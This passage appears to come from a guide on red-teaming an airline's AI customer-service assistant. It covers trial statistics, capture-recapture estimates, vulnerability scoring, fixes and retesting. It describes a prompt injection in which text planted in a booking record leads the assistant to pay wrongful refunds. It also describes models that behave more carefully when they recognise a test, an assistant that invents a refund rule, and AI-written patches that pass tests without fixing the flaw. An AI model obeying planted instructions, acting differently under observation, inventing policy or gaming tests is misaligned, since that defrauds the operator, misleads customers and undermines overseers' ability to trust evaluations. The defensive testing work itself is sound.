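If the airline started out thinking the two explanations were equally likely, the first row would lower its estimate that the assistant is risky from 50% to 18%. The second row would lower it only to 46%, because the absence of a failure in a test is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer.

How low the ratio needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a risky assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two explanations start out equally likely, the airline needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials when the risky rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

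If the risky rate is low enough, the airline can't run enough trials. Kaur sets the limit of a feasible test at 100,000 trials and finds that this many can't even halve the odds that a system is risky if the risky rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. They can't cut the odds to a hundredth if the rate is below about one in 11,000. These limits depend on the assumptions. A company that could run a million trials could certify rates ten times lower, and telling a risky system from a perfect one takes about half as many trials as telling it from one that is twice as safe. But some rates would still be too low to test on any plausible budget.

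A rate of one in 72,000 would mean about 14 failures in a million conversations. The airline could ignore 14 wrongful refunds of $200, but perhaps not 14 leaked passports. For rare and serious failures, the airline needs evidence other than clean trials, such as proof that the booking system will not return another passenger's record no matter what the model requests.

A single observed failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result. For a test of 520 prompts, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence about the failure rate when the risky assistant's rate is above about 0.13%, and a single failure is stronger below that. If the risky assistant's rate is 1%, a single failure in 520 trials would favour the acceptable assistant, because the risky one would be expected to fail about five times. But the failure still proves that the attack can work, and no number of clean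 trials can disprove that.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert's full campaign breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that it would take roughly 4,400 clean trials with fixed prompts to match this evidence, at a risky failure rate of 0.1%.

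A high success rate alone does not make a test useful. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 90% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind the airline has. If it breaks only 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. An airline that hires a team because it "breaks everything" should ask which systems the team has failed to break.

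Testers can estimate how often a campaign breaks an unsafe assistant by running campaigns against a positive control, a system they know is vulnerable. The airline could prepare a copy of its assistant with the fare check switched off and an instruction that makes the model too trusting, then count how many separate campaigns find the fraud. If only two of ten do, a clean result from one campaign against the real assistant is weak evidence that it is safe. It is harder to estimate how often a campaign would break an acceptable assistant, because the airline first has to decide how much failure is acceptable.

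The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones. To get a second trial, the airline needs a different tester, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the first attempt.

### Checking whether trials are independent

Automated runs can be correlated, just like repeated runs of one customer question. If the 300 trials consist of 30 attack wordings run ten times each, they may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials. In that case, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% even if the test found no failures.

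Testers can't tell from a clean result how strongly the runs are related, because every run has the same outcome. They can find out by running the same attacks on the weakened copy. Suppose the attacks succeed in 30 of 300 runs. If the runs were independent, about ten of the 30 wordings would never succeed. If instead 24 never succeed and the other six succeed five times each, the variance in successes per wording is about 4.6 times what chance would produce.

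Statisticians call this figure the design effect. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per wording and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.4 here, dividing 300 by 4.6 suggests that the runs are equivalent to about 65 independent trials. If the real assistant showed no failures, its true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 4.5%. Kaur treats this calculation as an approximation, and it assumes that the real assistant's runs are as closely related as the weakened copy's.

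Published results often leave out the information needed for this check. Kaur points to the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. Readers can estimate how many prompts can lead to a bad response, but not how often a user would receive one.

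### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

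Suppose the airline hires two teams that work separately. One finds 24 weaknesses and the other 18, with nine in common, so the airline knows of 24 + 18 − 9 = 33. The second team found nine of the first team's 24, or 37.5%. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 18 findings are 37.5% of a total of 48. Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a slightly lower figure:

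(24 + 1) × (18 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1 = 46.5

There are probably about 46 weaknesses, including 13 that are still unknown. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from the 33 already known to about 61, but it gives the airline reason to think the teams have probably missed something.

The calculation assumes that one team finding a weakness does not make the other team more likely to find it. Shared tools break this assumption. Suppose both teams start with the same scanner, and 15 of their findings overlap instead of nine. Together they now know of only 27 weaknesses, but the formula estimates a total of about 29. Coverage appears to have risen from 71% to 94%, although the teams have found fewer weaknesses. The same can happen if both teams read the same list of known attacks or use the same model to generate them.

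The results of Setia and colleagues allow Chapman's formula to be checked against a known total. Their inspecting judge caught 99 harms and their transcript judge caught 76, with 66 in common, so together they caught 109. The formula estimates a total of 114, which implies that the judges missed five. The real total was 127, so they missed 18. Some harms were hard for both judges to detect, so the overlap made the judges seem more thorough than they were.

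Adding a less similar source of evidence can help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the method to estimate how many actions were missing from an agent's logs when the software that collected them crashed. The two logs tended to lose the same actions, and when the estimate used only those logs, the true number fell within its margin of error in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical problems, so the success rate could be somewhat lower than 97%. Nothing in the failed estimates showed that they were wrong, so testers have to check the assumption by looking at how the teams worked.

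Grading mistakes distort the estimate in the other direction. Two teams are unlikely to report the same false alarm, so false alarms add to the totals without adding to the overlap. If six of the first team's 24 findings were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 46 to 35. Specialised teams also overlap less, so if one attacks the booking tools and the other studies the policy library, the formula will greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses. The airline should confirm and group the findings before comparing them, and ask both teams to test the same parts of the system with different methods.

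### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as with customers. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, and in OpenAI's November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Recognition makes a clean result harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model behaves better as a result.

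Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the tests and never fails when it does. Of 300 trials without a failure, only 60 would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and its normal failure rate could still be nearly 5%. If it recognised every test, running more trials would not help. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, combining several kinds of test may only measure that strategy.

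A positive control does not solve this problem. If the testers measured their campaign on a weakened copy that did not recognise the test, the campaign is less informative about the real assistant than they think.

The airline can test for the effect by changing only the clues. Half of the trials might use a passenger called Test User with the booking number 000000, while the other half use details that look like a real customer's. If the assistant pays wrongful refunds in two of 200 trials with the obvious clues and 14 of 200 without them, the testers should discard the results from the trials with obvious clues and make the rest of their tests more realistic. If the rates match, the clues may have no effect, or the assistant may have detected that both versions were tests. Comparing the results with a sample of real conversations can help show which explanation is right, but only for failures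 common enough to appear in the sample.

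## Ranking, fixing and retesting

Once the testers know which failures are real, the airline has to decide which to fix first, choose the fixes and check that they work. All three are harder with a language model, because a weakness may appear only occasionally and may have no complete fix.

### What a finding should record

Suppose the testers plant one instruction in the special-requests field of a booking, then hold 300 separate conversations about that booking on the copy of the service. The assistant pays a wrongful refund in nine of them, or 3%. Their report might contain this finding:

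| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The assistant obeys text in a booking record, and the payment service does not check the fare rules |
| Version and settings | The supplier's exact model version, the date, the temperature, and saved copies of the system prompt and tool definitions |
| Access needed | A customer account and one non-refundable booking |
| Attempts and successes | The planted text reached the model in 300 of 300 conversations. The model requested a refund in nine, and the payment service paid all nine |
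| Comparison | No refunds in 300 conversations without the planted text |
| Judge | A program compared the payments with the fare rules, and a person confirmed all nine |
| Consequence | Up to $200 per booking, with no limit on attempts |
| Evidence | Conversations and tool logs, with the attack text in a restricted file |
| Proposed fix | The payment service checks the fare rules before paying |

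The CVE Program, which gives known software flaws public identifiers, likewise recommends recording the configuration, login requirements and deployment conditions that an attack depends on. For an AI system, the number of attempts matters too. Nine successes in 300 attempts and one in 33 are both about 3%, but the true rate could be from 1.6% to 5.6% for the first and from 0.5% to 15% for the second.

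Sinha and colleagues expect the testers to demonstrate the weakness and represent its risk fairly, and they expect the system's owner to work with the testers on a fix.

### Scoring a weakness that works 3% of the time

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and assumes a reasonable worst case.

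The refund fraud works over the internet, needs only an ordinary customer account and changes a limited amount of data, so its base score is 5.3. The 3% success rate has no direct effect on that score. The attack complexity measure explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The attack requirements measure covers conditions the attacker does not fully control, such as a race between two processes that may take several attempts to win.

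A tester could argue that the model's randomness is such a condition, which would lower the score to 2.3 and the rating from medium to low. But the score would drop just as far for an attack that works 60% of the time, and competent testers could disagree about whether to lower it at all.

Ignoring the success rate makes some sense when the attacker can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, a fraudster has an even chance of getting a refund within 23 attempts and a 95% chance within 100. If the airline allowed only three attempts, the chance would be about 9%, so the rate would matter much more. FIRST's score excludes financial losses and the number of affected customers, which organisations can weigh separately.

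### What OWASP's score adds

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates this version to March 19. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include the agent's autonomy, its tools, its memory and how much its behaviour varies. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. *M* is 1 without effective protection and falls to 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

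The airline assistant acts without approval, takes instructions in ordinary language, keeps long-term memory and varies in its behaviour, which gives four factors a score of 1. Its limited tools, its narrow use of context and its partial logs score 0.5 each. It does not switch identities, work with other agents or modify itself, so *F* is 5.5. With *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the refund fraud scores:

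5.3 + 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 7.8

This formula also leaves out the success rate, and variable behaviour raises the score. If the assistant were fully predictable and paid the fraudster every time, *F* would be 4.5 and the score 7.4. So an attack that works 3% of the time can score higher than one that always works.

AIVSS also pushes most findings towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three findings critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. Older schemes have a similar problem. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other schemes and found little variation. However, it averaged scores from three language models before checking them by hand, and averaging can itself hide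 differences.

### Ranking three findings

The testers have two other findings to compare with the fraud. The airline's booking website doesn't check who owns a booking, so any logged-in customer can open another passenger's record. The assistant sometimes invents a rule that bereaved customers can claim a refund after they travel.

| Finding | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Website shows another passenger's booking | 7.1 (high) | 7.1 (high) |
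| Planted text triggers a refund | 5.3 (medium) | 7.8 (high) |
| Assistant invents a refund rule | 0 | 5.3 (medium) |

CVSS ranks the website first, while AIVSS ranks the fraud slightly higher because the website has none of the ten agent characteristics. OWASP advises treating findings in the same band as equivalent, so in practice AIVSS ranks these two equally. AIVSS keeps the CVSS order of two findings about the same agent if their factors, threat level and protection are the same, because it moves both scores the same fraction of the way towards 10.

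Neither system measures how serious the invented rule is. The rule involves no attacker and doesn't expose, alter or block any data, so its CVSS score is zero. Its AIVSS score of 5.3 reflects only the assistant's general characteristics, so a harmless reply from the same assistant would score the same. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) argues that CVSS needs adapting for agents that produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. The article comes from Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, where rewards often depend on severity, so a tester paid by CVSS score would earn nothing for finding the invented rule.

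Yet that rule could cost the airline the most money. If 20 customers a month relied on it and each cost the airline as much as the damages in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the total would be about $13,000 a month. A fraudster who made one attempt on each of 500 bookings could expect to gain about $3,000.

The airline should probably fix the website first, because the flaw works every time and exposes every passenger. For the other two, estimates of how often they happen and what they cost are more useful than either score. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method to help organisations choose an action for each finding.

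### Classes and instances

Programmers can eliminate the website flaw by adding the missing ownership check. The refund fraud is harder to fix, because blocking one planted instruction leaves countless other wordings that might work. Attackers may also be able to plant instructions in a passenger's name, a travel agent's note or a policy passage.

Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting such weaknesses as classes, with each working attack as a separate instance. Security teams already do something similar with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of weakness, and CVE records, which each describe one occurrence in a particular product.

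For the airline, the class is "the assistant obeys instructions in retrieved text", and the refund through the special-requests field is one instance. If the airline makes the payment service check the fare rules, it can close that instance. It should keep the class open, because the assistant might still obey other planted instructions, such as one to misstate a baggage fee.

### What each fix removes and costs

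| Fix | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Some attacks across every channel | A lower but probably not zero success rate | The model may ignore legitimate instructions |
| Filtering the input | Text that resembles known attacks | Attacks that resemble ordinary notes | Some customers' legitimate requests fail |
| Narrower tool permissions | A particular harmful action, however the attacker words the request | Misuse within the remaining permissions, and false answers | The assistant cannot handle some legitimate exceptions |
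| Human approval | Harmful actions that a clerk recognises | Those the clerk misses | Customers wait, and staff spend time on approvals |
| Better error handling | Repeated payments and made-up answers after a fault | Attacks while everything is working | More delays and handovers |

The airline can't retrain a model it rents, so it depends on the supplier for that fix. It can add a filter quickly, but the *AutoDojo* experiment showed how much legitimate work a filter can block.

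A fare check in the payment service protects against the refund fraud however the request is worded. It would also refuse goodwill refunds that the rules don't cover, so the airline could send those to a clerk. If the airline pays 400 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all would take more than 13 hours of staff time. If 5% are exceptions, approving only those would take 40 minutes. With fewer requests, the clerk would also be less likely to approve them out of habit.

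OWASP similarly advises limiting an agent's autonomy, tools or memory when these account for most of a finding's score. This advice follows partly from the formula, which raises the score for each of these characteristics. The formula also limits how much a fix can lower the score. Even if the fare check stopped every wrongful refund, the protection factor would lower the fraud's score only from 7.8 to 5.2. OWASP describes this limit as provisional.

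The invented refund rule needs different repairs. The airline can add the missing policy passage and make the software transfer the customer to a person when the policy search fails. Narrower payment permissions would not stop the assistant from giving her false information.

The airline might ask an AI model to write the code for these fixes, but an engineer should check the result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complex flaws in ordinary software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the software did. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the cause, and others closed only some of the routes. Stronger models have appeared since, and six difficult flaws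 are a small sample, but a retest should check for both mistakes.

### Testing the fix

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends estimating the risk that remains after a fix, then retesting. The airline's retest needs four parts:

1. **Repeat the original cases.** The testers use the same conversations and settings, with enough runs to detect a change. If the fix did nothing, an attack with a 3% success rate would still fail 50 times in a row 22% of the time. It would fail 300 times in a row only about once in 10,000.
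2. **Try fresh variants.** Somebody who did not design the fix writes new wordings and places them in other channels, such as passengers' names and policy passages.
3. **Let the tester adapt.** The tester learns how the fix works and tries to get around it, since many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.
4. **Check legitimate requests.** These should include cases that resemble attacks, such as a staff note in a booking that authorises a refund.

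Suppose the airline tries a filter and a fare check separately and gets these results:

| Test | No fix | Filter | Fare check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds in 300 runs of the original attack | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongful refunds in 300 runs of fresh variants | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrongful refunds in 300 runs adapted to the fix | Not applicable | 17 | 0 |
| Correct refunds for 200 eligible customers | 190 | 171 | 188 |

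If the airline repeated only the original attack, the two fixes would look equally good. The other tests show that attackers can get around the filter and that it blocks many legitimate refunds. The drop from 190 to 188 with the fare check could easily be due to chance.

The testers should also check the tool logs. With the fare check in place, the model might still request a wrongful refund in nine of 300 conversations, even though the payment service rejects all nine. That would mean the model is as easy to mislead as before, which will matter if the airline gives it another tool.

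### How a regression suite wears out

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after each change to catch faults that have returned. NeuralTrust reports that OWASP's manual recommends adding successful attacks to such a suite. The airline would add the refund attack, some legitimate refunds and the questions that led the assistant to invent rules.

The suite becomes a poorer measure of safety once developers use it to improve the system. A model trained on the attacks may learn to recognise those particular messages while still obeying others like them. Developers can also overfit the suite by using it to choose a system prompt, even if they don't train the model. Suppose the airline compares 20 system prompts on 100 attacks, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. If the failures are independent, the prompt with the best score will fail on only about five attacks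 on average. The airline would appear to have halved the failure rate, but the difference would be due to chance.

The testers can guard against this by keeping a second set of cases that the developers never see. If failures fall from 10% to 1% on the known cases but only to 8% on the hidden ones, the developers have mostly fixed those particular known cases. The hidden cases also become less useful if the airline keeps using them to choose between versions, so the testers need to replace some of them regularly. They should keep the old cases, since an old attack can start working again.

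### When to test again

The airline doesn't need to repeat the whole test after every change. It can start with the failures that the change is most likely to affect:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Attacks, hallucination, responses to faults and ordinary tasks |
| System prompt | The behaviour the new wording targets, plus attacks, handovers and ordinary tasks |
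| Tool or its permissions | Every text channel that could trigger the tool, its error handling and legitimate uses |
| Document library | Questions about the changed policies, conflicting documents and planted instructions |

Even a minor edit to the system prompt should trigger a short general test, because it can affect several behaviors at once. An instruction to be more helpful, for example, might increase both guessing and wrongful refunds. A larger refund limit can make an old finding more serious without changing its success rate, so the airline should rank that finding again.

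Suppliers can change a model without telling the airline, so the airline also needs to run a small test on a regular schedule. If the failure rate rises above its normal range, the testers can run the full suite. They should save the judge's version with the results, since a new judge alone can change the failure rate.

### Do organisations fix what testers find?

The available figures suggest that companies have not fixed most of the serious flaws that testers found in their AI applications. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and so benefits if companies worry about untested AI. Its April 2026 press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, reports that companies had fixed 38% of high-risk findings in applications built on language models, the lowest rate for any type of application Cobalt tests. Cobalt rated 32% of AI findings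 high-risk, compared with 12% of all findings.

Similarly, two out of three high-risk AI findings were unresolved in Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026). According to Lagonsin's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026), Cobalt's annual report used test results from more than 2,700 organisations and a survey of 450 security professionals. But not all of those tests covered AI, and companies that buy penetration tests may not be typical.

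A year earlier, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reported that companies had fixed 21% of the flaws found in their generative AI applications. The rise to 38% may not be an improvement, because the earlier figure may not have been limited to high-risk findings. The same release says that companies had resolved 69% of serious findings across all types of system, so AI applications were probably well behind.

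A low repair rate can have causes other than neglect. If many of the AI findings are recent, companies have had less time to fix them. Some weaknesses have no complete fix, and a company may have limited the damage with a control elsewhere while the finding stays open. To separate these cases, the airline should record whether it has removed each weakness, reduced its effects, accepted the risk or done nothing.

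Resistance and inertia within organisations can also make red-teaming less effective, according to *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did AI red-teaming or closely related work. The study also found that some subtle risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

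Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research on teams working on AI ethics, which found that pressure to launch products pushed ethical concerns aside and that reorganisations broke up working relationships and erased institutional memory. Security findings could be neglected or forgotten for the same reasons. The airline's fare check, for example, needs work from the payments team, which may never have met the testers and may have other deadlines. A named manager should therefore be responsible for each finding, with dates for the fix and the retest, and a senior manager should sign off on any serious risk the airline decides to accept.
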